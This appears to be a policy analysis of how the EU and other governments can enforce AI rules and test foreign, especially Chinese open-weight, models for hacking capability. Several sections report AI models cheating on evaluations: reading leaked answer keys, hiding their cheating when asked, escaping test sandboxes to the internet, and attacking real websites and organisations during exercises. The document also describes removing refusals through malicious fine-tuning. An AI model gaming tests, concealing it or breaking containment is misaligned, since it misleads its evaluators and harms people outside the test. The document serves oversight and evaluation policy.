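The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler. His firm, Prighter, sells representation services to model developers, so he is well placed to know when the requests arrived but also has a commercial interest in developers taking them seriously. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mondaq may have taken its date from a LinkedIn post about compliance with the Act by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. She posted it on the weekend of 29–30 August, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September.

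More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received letters. The Commission has not named them, but the news site Arab48 reported in October that some were Chinese. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* reports that the questions covered copyright and the safety and security of models.

The safety questions covered how developers protect their models, whether they use outside evaluators and how they monitor a model once it is on the market. The copyright questions went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. Mondaq puts more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone, whereas the press reports give that as the total. Either way, fewer developers had to explain their dangerous-capability tests than received letters.

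In November, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in Lisbon that all the companies had replied, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. If Chinese companies were among them, this is mildly encouraging, because it suggests some developers outside Western governments' practical reach will at least answer a letter. But answering takes little effort, and the Commission has not published the replies or said how complete they are.

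On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Both companies had filed incident reports, but Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said a formal investigation was a possible next step. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission's action as questioning.

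Two legal disputes could give developers grounds to resist:

- **Tests before release.** Some experts think that the escapes fall under the Act's exclusion for testing before release, which does not extend to tests in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports. A Commission official took the view that the Act can apply if a model breaks out and affects the EU market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, also reported that lawyers contested the Act's reach.
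- **Outside evaluators.** Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have external experts test them. Article 55 contains no such requirement, as CSIS noted. The Code of Practice asks for outside evaluation in many cases, but a developer that has not signed it could say that it meets its duties another way.

### The Commission's own evaluation

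Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check whether the developer is complying when the documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel of independent scientists. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission depended on developers to volunteer access until August 2026. In May OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. UK AISI had already tested Mythos. No British statute required Anthropic to allow this, and the institute got access through goodwill and its technical reputation.

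The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) now lets the Commission require much deeper access. The Commission may ask for the source code, the weights, the servers that host the model and the ability to inspect and alter the system while it runs. It can get any level of access that the developer gives its own employees. This would let evaluators test what the model can do with its safeguards removed. The Commission can also make the developer stop logging what the evaluators do. Otherwise the developer could learn the test questions and train its next model to pass them.

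The regulation also requires the Commission to consider conflicts of interest when appointing an expert, including shared ownership, management or staff, and contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. That could make recruitment difficult, because many people who know how to test frontier models have recently worked for the companies that build them.

Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do with these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission is building secure environments so that it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

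A developer that refuses access faces a fine of up to the same maximum. Commission officials cannot enter a data centre in California or Hangzhou and copy the weights. If the developer has published the weights, the Commission can download them and run most tests without the developer's cooperation.

### Measures after a bad result

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to meet its documentation duties, to mitigate a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request mitigation only after an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The article attaches no such condition to the more drastic steps of restriction, withdrawal and recall, which need only be necessary and appropriate. If the Commission requested a recall without test evidence, the developer would still probably challenge it as disproportionate, so a careful official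 would evaluate the model first if time allowed.

The AI Office may talk to the developer before requesting a measure. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. This spares the developer a fine and a public finding against it, and gives the Commission a remedy without years of litigation.

In an urgent case, the Commission may not have time to evaluate the model. The implementing regulation lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. There must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act. A developer that releases a model with systemic risk without evaluating it has already broken Article 55, so the Commission would not have to complete its own tests to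 show an infringement. It would still need some evidence of a risk of serious damage.

The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a measure requested under Article 93. Article 101 does not list defiance of an interim order as a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission would probably have to base such a fine on the underlying breach.

### Calculating the fine

The maximum fine depends on the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year:

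maximum fine = 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, since 15 ÷ 0.03 = 500.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

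The maximum fine is never below €15 million, which makes the law harsher on small developers. For Zhipu, a fine of that size would have been more than a third of its 2024 revenue. The Commission does not have to impose the maximum. It must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and it must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what the developer had promised under the Code of Practice.

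Before fining a developer, the Commission sends it preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The Court of Justice of the EU can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These safeguards are reasonable, but with them a fine will usually come too late to stop a release. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which in other fields grow for as long as a company disobeys, but sets no rate for them.

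A developer cannot easily wait for the case to expire. The Commission has five years after the conduct ends to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a new request for information, restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years. Once the fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it. Each attempt to enforce payment restarts the five years, and the implementing regulation sets no overall limit. A developer that has nothing in Europe today could still owe the money when it wants to open an office there.

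### Why a fine may go uncollected

Inside the EU, national authorities enforce a Commission fine through their ordinary civil procedure, much as they would a court judgment, under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. They can seize a developer's bank accounts or property and, in principle, collect money that European customers owe the developer.

To collect a fine outside the EU, the Commission would have to ask a foreign court, and courts seldom enforce another state's public penalties. A court may well enforce a foreign judgment that one company owes another money for a broken contract. But a fine serves the policy of the state that imposes it, and judges do not want to use their own state's power to carry out a foreign government's policies. The US Supreme Court stated the rule in 1825: "The courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." The model statute on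 foreign money judgments that most US states have adopted also excludes fines and other penalties. Treaties can override the rule, but the EU has none with the US or China that covers fines under the AI Act.

Clearview AI shows what can follow. This American company built a facial-recognition service from billions of photographs that it copied from the internet, including photographs of Europeans. European data protection authorities found that this broke EU privacy law and imposed the following penalties:

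| Country | Year | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2023 | €5.2 million for ignoring the first decision |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for continued violations |

These fines total almost €96 million, excluding the conditional Dutch amount. Clearview responded to the Dutch fine by saying it had no office or customers in the EU, and called the decision unenforceable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, arguing that the authorities had found no way to enforce their fines and bans. None of the authorities had reported collecting any money by then. The Dutch authority had also said it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable, which might at least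 make travel to Europe risky for them.

Britain's data protection regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023, ruling that the company's work for foreign police and security agencies was outside the regulator's jurisdiction. A higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025 and sent the case back. More than three years after the fine, the regulator had mainly established that it had legal jurisdiction.

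Legal action worked better against parties within the jurisdiction. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police about €250,000 for using Clearview unlawfully. Clearview itself could ignore a European regulator, but it had to deal with the courts in the United States, its home country. Private plaintiffs there won a settlement that gave them a 23% stake in the company, which a federal judge approved in 2025.

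Unlike Clearview, OpenAI and Google have valuable European business that a large unpaid fine would put at risk. A small laboratory that publishes weights and earns its money in China is much closer to Clearview's position.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

On 28 January 2025, soon after DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide, Italy's data protection authority gave the two Chinese companies behind it 20 days to say what personal data they collected and whether they stored it in China. The companies replied within two days that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority called this answer wholly insufficient, ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, and opened an investigation.

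The order had some effect. The chatbot's app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before, and it stayed unavailable to new users for some time. But people who already had the app could reportedly still use it, and at least some Italians could still reach the website. The order concerned personal data, so it did not cover DeepSeek's published weights. Anyone in Italy could still download them and run the model without sending any data to China.

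DeepSeek later proved more cooperative with a different Italian regulator. In June 2025 the competition and consumer authority opened a case over DeepSeek's failure to warn users clearly that its chatbot could invent facts. It closed the case in early January 2026 after the companies behind the chatbot made binding commitments to improve the warnings. However, rewriting a warning takes little effort, so the case is weak evidence that DeepSeek would give a foreign government its weights before release or delay a model that failed a test.

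OpenAI had reacted differently when the same data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in March 2023. It blocked Italian users, negotiated, and restored the service within about a month with new privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data. OpenAI had no office in Italy that the authority could search, but it wanted the Italian market and probably also wanted to keep other European authorities from following Italy's example.

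### Access to the market as leverage

A government can bar a developer from its market without a foreign court's help, and losing a market can matter more to the developer than a fine. This gives the EU considerable leverage over companies that sell hosted models there. Big technology companies change their products under this kind of pressure. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, and in September Google changed its search results to stop favouring its other services, as etailment reports.

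Developers can also put pressure on governments by withholding their models. In 2024 Meta withheld its new multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from the EU, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. Its later licences denied people and companies based there the rights to such models. A developer that thinks a market is not worth the cost of compliance can leave it, and local businesses then press their government to relax the rules. A small country is especially exposed to this pressure because it offers few customers, while its testing requirement costs a developer about as much as a large country's.

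The threat of exclusion from the EU is even weaker against a developer that publishes its model's weights. An excluded developer of hosted models loses its European customers' payments, but an open-weight developer loses only what it earned there from its own hosted version and other services. That may be very little if it gives its models away to gain users or prestige.

Some open-weight developers, though, have more assets and business in Europe than others. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models but also rents out cloud computing from data centres in Germany, so the Commission has assets it could seize and a business it could restrict. If the Commission can count the whole group's turnover, the maximum fine would be more than $3 billion. Moonshot and DeepSeek have much less in Europe. Before choosing a sanction, an official should find out what else the developer sells, where it is paid and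 whether it plans to expand, since the model itself may earn almost nothing.

A US bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would make market access depend directly on testing. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would require anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ operations to develop a model to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A developer that did not comply could not deploy the model in interstate or foreign commerce, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Congress has not passed the bill, and like the others it will lapse in January 2027 unless it passes before then.

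The American market is large enough that most commercial developers would accept a test to stay in it, and a rule that also covers American companies would be easier to defend under trade law than one aimed at China. But the bill has the usual problem with compute thresholds, since it would not have covered Kimi K2. It would also place the duty mainly on the developer. If a Chinese laboratory published untested weights, the daily penalty would be as hard to collect as a fine on Clearview, and in practice the burden would fall on American companies that host or build on the model.

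Market access also works as leverage only if passing the test secures it. Several governments barred DeepSeek from official devices in 2025, mostly because of concerns about data security and Chinese state influence, and a good result on a biology test would not have lifted those bans. A developer that expects to be excluded whatever its results has little reason to submit its model. Governments that want Chinese developers to cooperate would need to say which restrictions they would lift after a satisfactory result, and some may be unwilling to lift any.

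### The risk of trade retaliation

A developer's own government may treat a fine or exclusion as an attack on its industry. In a February 2025 memorandum, President Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and rules that burden American technology companies. In August he threatened countries that kept such rules with further tariffs and limits on exports of American chips. In December the US Trade Representative's office warned that it could impose fees or restrictions on European service companies, and named possible targets including SAP, Spotify and Mistral, the French AI developer.

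The Commission replied that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory, and that its rules apply equally to all companies there. The equal-treatment argument is fairly strong for the AI Act, which also binds Mistral, a French company. According to ECO, Virkkunen also pointed out in Lisbon that several American states were investigating the AI companies too. The July 2026 fine on Google shows that the threats have not stopped the Commission from enforcing its digital laws.

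The EU can retaliate. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, allows tariffs, limits on trade in services and exclusion from public contracts when another country uses economic pressure to change EU policy. But a qualified majority of member states must first agree that coercion has taken place, and those that export heavily to the United States may hesitate. China has leverage too, as it showed in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare earths during its tariff dispute with the United States.

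The cost of retaliation depends little on the size of the fine. A €15 million penalty on an AI laboratory could lead to tariffs that cost far more, on industries such as cars or wine that had nothing to do with the model. The Commission therefore has reason to settle for binding commitments where it can, and to save fines and exclusion for cases where its evidence of danger is strong enough to persuade member states that the dispute is worth having.

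## Testing a model without its developer's help, and reading the result

A government can test many foreign models without their developers' cooperation, by downloading published weights or buying access to a hosted version as any customer can. Neither route requires the legal powers described above, and government evaluators have tested several Chinese models without using them. It is harder to work out what a result means and whether it justifies action.

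### Three routes to a model

| Route | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary customer can get the model to do, and how well its safeguards hold | Capabilities that the safeguards hide; anything before release |
| Downloaded weights | What the model can do on the evaluator's own servers, including after further training | Safeguards that run only on the developer's servers; anything before publication |
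| Access agreed with the developer | What the model can do before release and with its filters off | Whatever the developer does not permit or allow time for |

Testing through the public interface is easiest but usually reveals the least about what a model can do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that safeguards can hide a model's capabilities, and that limits on the number of requests can leave evaluators with too few results to analyse. For example, SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, could not finish its cyber benchmark on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

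Testing through a public interface also sends every question to the developer's servers. The developer could train its next model on the questions or close the evaluator's account. A government should not run a secret test of knowledge about biological weapons on a server in another country.

Downloading the weights avoids both problems. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights of this Chinese open-weight model from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It then checked its setup by reproducing the scores that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had published on two benchmarks, because setup mistakes can make a model look weaker than it is. On mathematics tests, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Developers are keen to correct mistakes that lower their model's mathematics scores, but they don't have the same reason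 to correct a low score on a hacking test.

With the developer's agreement, evaluators can test a model before its release. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators can only send requests and read the answers, though the developer may give them a version that does not refuse. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers everything, including the ability to train the model further. Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous capability, but developers worry about leaks and the staff time required. Developers also tend to give evaluators little time. UK AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

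Anyone who downloads a model's weights has white-box access to it for as long as they want. They lack the developer's information about its training data and internal tests, and they need enough expensive chips to run it. But a government may still be able to test an open-weight model from an uncooperative Chinese laboratory more thoroughly than a hosted model from a friendly American one.

### Why an open-weight model needs a harder test

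Two evaluators' findings about GLM-5.2's safeguards seem to conflict, but both make sense if the model's refusals depended mainly on how the request was worded. CAISI gave the model 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them. It refused none of ten other tasks, which involved building exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) without an openly malicious purpose. SaferAI found no refusals on offensive cyber tasks or on biology tasks with both harmless and harmful uses, according to The Next Web, which relied on a TechCrunch report.

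The exact refusal rate of an open-weight model matters little, since users can remove the refusals. CAISI left them in place and describes its misuse results as a lower bound because they cover only what people can achieve through prompting. Such a test shows what a casual user could get from the model. A more determined user could remove the refusals, which exposes skills the model already has, and also train it on the kind of task they want it to do, which may add new skills. An evaluator should therefore test the effects of both, ideally before the developer publishes the weights.

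Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could be made. Its researchers trained the model not to refuse requests and then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, which they called malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI's paper on the experiment, *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open-weight LLMs*, reported that even the retrained version did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability in both fields. The retrained version may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but OpenAI did not think it advanced the frontier much, and went ahead with releasing gpt-oss-120b.

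METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the company's three other biology evaluations, but not on this one. METR wanted OpenAI to train the model on material closer to ProtocolQA and to check that the test was sound. OpenAI did both. It found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and reran all the models on a corrected one. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the recommendations, while METR's table lists eight as adopted, including five of the six urgent ones.

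The sixth urgent recommendation was that OpenAI explain what would lead it to rate a model "High". OpenAI first replied that it made a holistic judgement. It later said that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore judge how hard OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous, but they cannot tell which score would have stopped the release.

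METR's review was also narrow. METR could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. The review covered only attackers with modest resources. It left out the possibility that a biology company might retrain the model at great expense and publish the result, which people with very little money could then use. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its text. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to a confidential draft, although METR says its conclusions did not change.

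A government could run the same kind of experiment on any open-weight model without asking the developer. It would need people who can train models well, and it would have to guard the resulting model, which may be more dangerous than the original. CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro probably underestimate them slightly, because UK AISI made no special effort to improve their performance. An official should treat these published scores as minimum estimates.

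### The assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The main public evidence about its dangerous capabilities is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July. The assessment covers only hacking and is based on two tests.

The first, ExploitBench, uses 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each one, the model has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for milestones from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target and so take it over.

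The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to do the rest alone, using at most 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
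| Exploits achieving code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The US score on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2's count of code executions come from The Decoder's account of the assessment. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. Four hosted models had completed it in earlier testing, the best two in six and seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

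UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable business systems if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access to the network. They attach several caveats:

- The simulated network has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model loses nothing by setting off alerts. Its designers also built in a path that leads to success, which a real network may not have.
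- The results are preliminary and come from a small set of tests. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run.
- The estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber capability relies on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the estimates for other models.
- The American models ran with their system-level safeguards off. Members of the public use them with those safeguards on.

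The assessment shows that American models are better at hacking, but an attacker cannot easily get that full performance from them. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3's weights, however, can get all the performance the institutes measured, and possibly more after further training. UK AISI said in July that it intended to test Kimi K3 in the same way as other open-weight models once the weights were out, but its blog still listed no such test in late November.

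### What ten attempts can show

Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, which gives only a very imprecise estimate of its true success rate. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from about 0.3% to 45%. If the true rate is near the low end, even one success in ten was very unlikely.

The assessment could also easily have recorded no success at all. If a model succeeds in a proportion p of attempts, and each attempt is independent:

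chance of no success in n attempts = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model's true success rate at an attack is 10%, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Evaluators who saw no successes might report that the model could not complete the attack. They would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

| True success rate | Chance that ten attempts show no success | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
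|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

More attempts need not cost much. UK AISI estimated that a full run of the network attack with GLM-5.2 cost about $46 at the developer's advertised prices, so 29 runs would cost around $1,300. Kimi K3's price may differ, and a hosted service may limit the number of runs. But an agency that has the weights should run more than ten attempts when a serious decision depends on the result.

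Attackers can repeat their attempts too. A model with a 10% success rate has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 tries. Against a real company, failed attempts may alert the defenders, which makes repetition riskier than in a simulation. An attacker could avoid some of that risk by attacking 22 poorly monitored companies once each.

Kimi K3 seems worse at this task than the best American models. If it had the same success rate as the model that succeeded seven times in ten, a gap this wide would appear only about 2% of the time, and the average step reached also suggests that it is worse. The finding of zero code executions in 41 tasks is less conclusive, because the true rate could still be up to about 9%, and that limit applies only to vulnerabilities similar to those in the test.

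A single genuine success is enough to show that a model has a capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls such results lower bounds on what the model can do. Failures are weaker evidence, because a better prompt, more attempts or more computing power might have changed the outcome. UK AISI has found that letting AI agents use more computing power changes both their measured capability and how fast frontier AI seems to be advancing. An official should therefore ask how many attempts the evaluators made, what limits they set and how hard they tried to draw out the model's best performance.

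### Cheating and containment

Test scores can also be too high. A model may find a copy of the answer or exploit a fault in the test, and so appear to have solved a problem it avoided. UK AISI found that every model it checked for this behaviour attempted to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. According to The Decoder, the rates in its cyber tests ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. When a model succeeds only once, as Kimi K3 did, cheating in a single run could account for the result. Evaluators should read the full record of any run that a decision depends on.

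Kimi K3 has cheated in at least one other test. On 5 August 2026 Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity research firm, announced that the model had left a sandbox (a closed practice system) and reached the internet. Frontier Security ran the test using software from UK AISI, as The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) makes clear. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg report, described the sandbox as coming from UK AISI, which could give the impression that the British government had run the test. Accounts of the fault differ slightly. The Next Web refers to a misconfiguration that left the sandbox's internet connection open, while the intelligence firm RANE (2026) places the misconfiguration in UK AISI's software. Neither Moonshot nor UK AISI had commented when Bloomberg published its report.

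Kimi K3 was given a defensive security task. It found that it could reach GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so it downloaded the benchmark's answer key and read the solution. It did not attack anyone. Frontier Security's founder, Yaron Singer, told Bloomberg that the missing guardrails make Kimi K3 "a very good hacking model". The incident is poor evidence for that claim, because using an open internet connection takes little hacking skill. It does show that Kimi K3, like other models, will take a shortcut if it finds one, and that Frontier Security's sandbox was not closed off from the internet.

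Other tests have caused harm outside the test environment. In July the security company Irregular told OpenAI about an exercise in which OpenAI's models had instructions to break into a fictional target. The models were operating on the assumption that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, and one model exploited a real website.

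UK AISI had its own incident, separate from the one with Kimi K3, while comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. It had given the models internet access, since a human attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full capability. Some of the agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. In October, AISI published an account of why one of them, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others install). AISI has since changed its security arrangements, but says there is more to do.

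A model tested without internet access may do worse than it would for a real attacker, but a model with access can harm people who never agreed to take part in the test. Frontier Security recommends blocking network access by default, allowing only the few connections that a test needs, and checking what the model did as well as its final answer. These are sensible minimum rules. A government testing a foreign model on its own servers should apply them especially strictly if it has removed the model's refusals or trained it to be more dangerous, because the government would be responsible for whatever the model did and the developer would not be there to notice problems.

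### Earlier tests of Chinese models, and slow publication

CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese models since 2025. In the first, it found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance and security. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

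Open-weight models now seem to lag hosted models by less in hacking. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like hosted models released four to seven months earlier, while the gap through most of 2025 was six to ten months. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* places GLM-5.2 in the same range but reports that it was less reliable and failed every task in one suite of long attacks. Similar conclusions from three evaluators using different tests are more convincing than any one score. But UK AISI warns that the result does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that hosted models made in April 2026.

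These comparisons are useful only if they are published in time. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do with them. This is one person's account, but its author formerly led AI diplomacy at the State Department and was in government at the time. Later evaluations appeared sooner. CAISI published its results on Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the model's release. CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights, and released the report nine days later.

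The Kimi K3 assessment took seven days and was the only one of these to appear before the weights did. To work that quickly, the evaluators had to accept fewer tests and a wider margin of error. That was a reasonable choice, since a more precise report in September could not have affected the release. But a quick result may soon be outdated. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced a new model, GLM-5.3, on 14 August, about three weeks after the assessment. Z.ai said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. An agency that wants to keep up needs a standing team and tests prepared in advance. Just Security estimates that $60 million a year would give CAISI a robust operation, including regular evaluations of Chinese models.

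Chinese institutions test these models as well. In July 2025 CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, published risk ratings for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. It rated nine of them medium risk. Most of the institute's reported results are anonymous, so a foreign government cannot tell which model did badly and would still have to run its own tests.

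### What should count as failing

The Kimi K3 assessment does not say whether the model passed or failed, because neither institute had a standard for the model to meet. A government could set an absolute threshold and fail any model that can do a specified dangerous thing. Or it could judge how much risk a model adds, given what people can already do with other models, as Anderljung and colleagues' definition of a dangerous capability implies.

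An absolute threshold is easier to announce in advance and to apply equally to every developer. Kimi K3 would fail a rule that no open-weight model should be able to complete an attack on a small corporate network on its own, and one success would be enough to show it. On present evidence, it would pass a rule based on code execution in a modern browser. But once a freely available model has exceeded the threshold, blocking the next one prevents very little harm.

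Added risk is closer to what a government can change, but its size depends on the baseline. The fairest baseline is probably the best open-weight model already available. In July that was GLM-5.2, and Kimi K3 did better on both tests. Kimi K3 also seems to have been the first open-weight model to complete the network attack. It adds no risk compared with the best American models with their safeguards off, but that is the wrong baseline for misuse because the public cannot use them that way. The nonprofit FAR.AI did find hundreds of prompts that broadly defeat the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, The Next Web reports, but a developer can repair such weaknesses after it learns of them.

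A bigger problem with added risk is that small increases accumulate. CAISI's results on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software vulnerabilities, provide an example. Suppose a regulator had allowed each new open-weight model to score up to ten points more than the best one already released:

| Open-weight model | Released | CVE-Bench score | Increase over the previous best | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
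| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 26.7 | – | Starting point |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | 36.0 | 9.3 | Pass |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | 42.2 | 6.2 | Pass |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 50.5 | 8.3 | Pass |

Every model passes, yet the score almost doubles in ten months. The regulator would never have had a reason to act, even if it would have rejected the final score at the start. The rule also rewards developers for waiting, since whoever releases second faces a more lenient test. Measuring every model against what was available on a fixed date would avoid this, although that baseline would gradually become an absolute threshold.

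A government would do best to use both standards, with an absolute threshold to decide whether to act on a result at all and added risk to help decide which action to take. If a model crosses the threshold but is no better than others that anyone can download, restricting it will achieve little, and the result is mainly a reason to strengthen defences. If it crosses the threshold and is clearly ahead of those models, delaying or restricting it may prevent real harm.

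The government also has to decide how sure it needs to be, since it could be wrong in either direction. A wrong pass lets a dangerous model out. A wrong fail keeps a useful one from people who need it, and may provoke the developer's government for nothing. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, restricting it is the better choice when:

p > cost of a wrong fail ÷ (cost of a wrong fail + cost of a wrong pass)

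If a wrong pass would do nine times as much harm as a wrong fail, the government should act once it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. That threshold rises to 50% if the two errors would be equally harmful. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the formula shows that requiring near-certainty before acting makes sense only if a wrong pass would do much less harm than a wrong fail.

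Wrongly passing a hosted model often does fairly little harm, but wrongly passing an open-weight model can't be undone once the weights are public. Wrongly failing an open-weight model also does harm. UK AISI notes that organisations can run these models privately, adapt them and rely on them not to change. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

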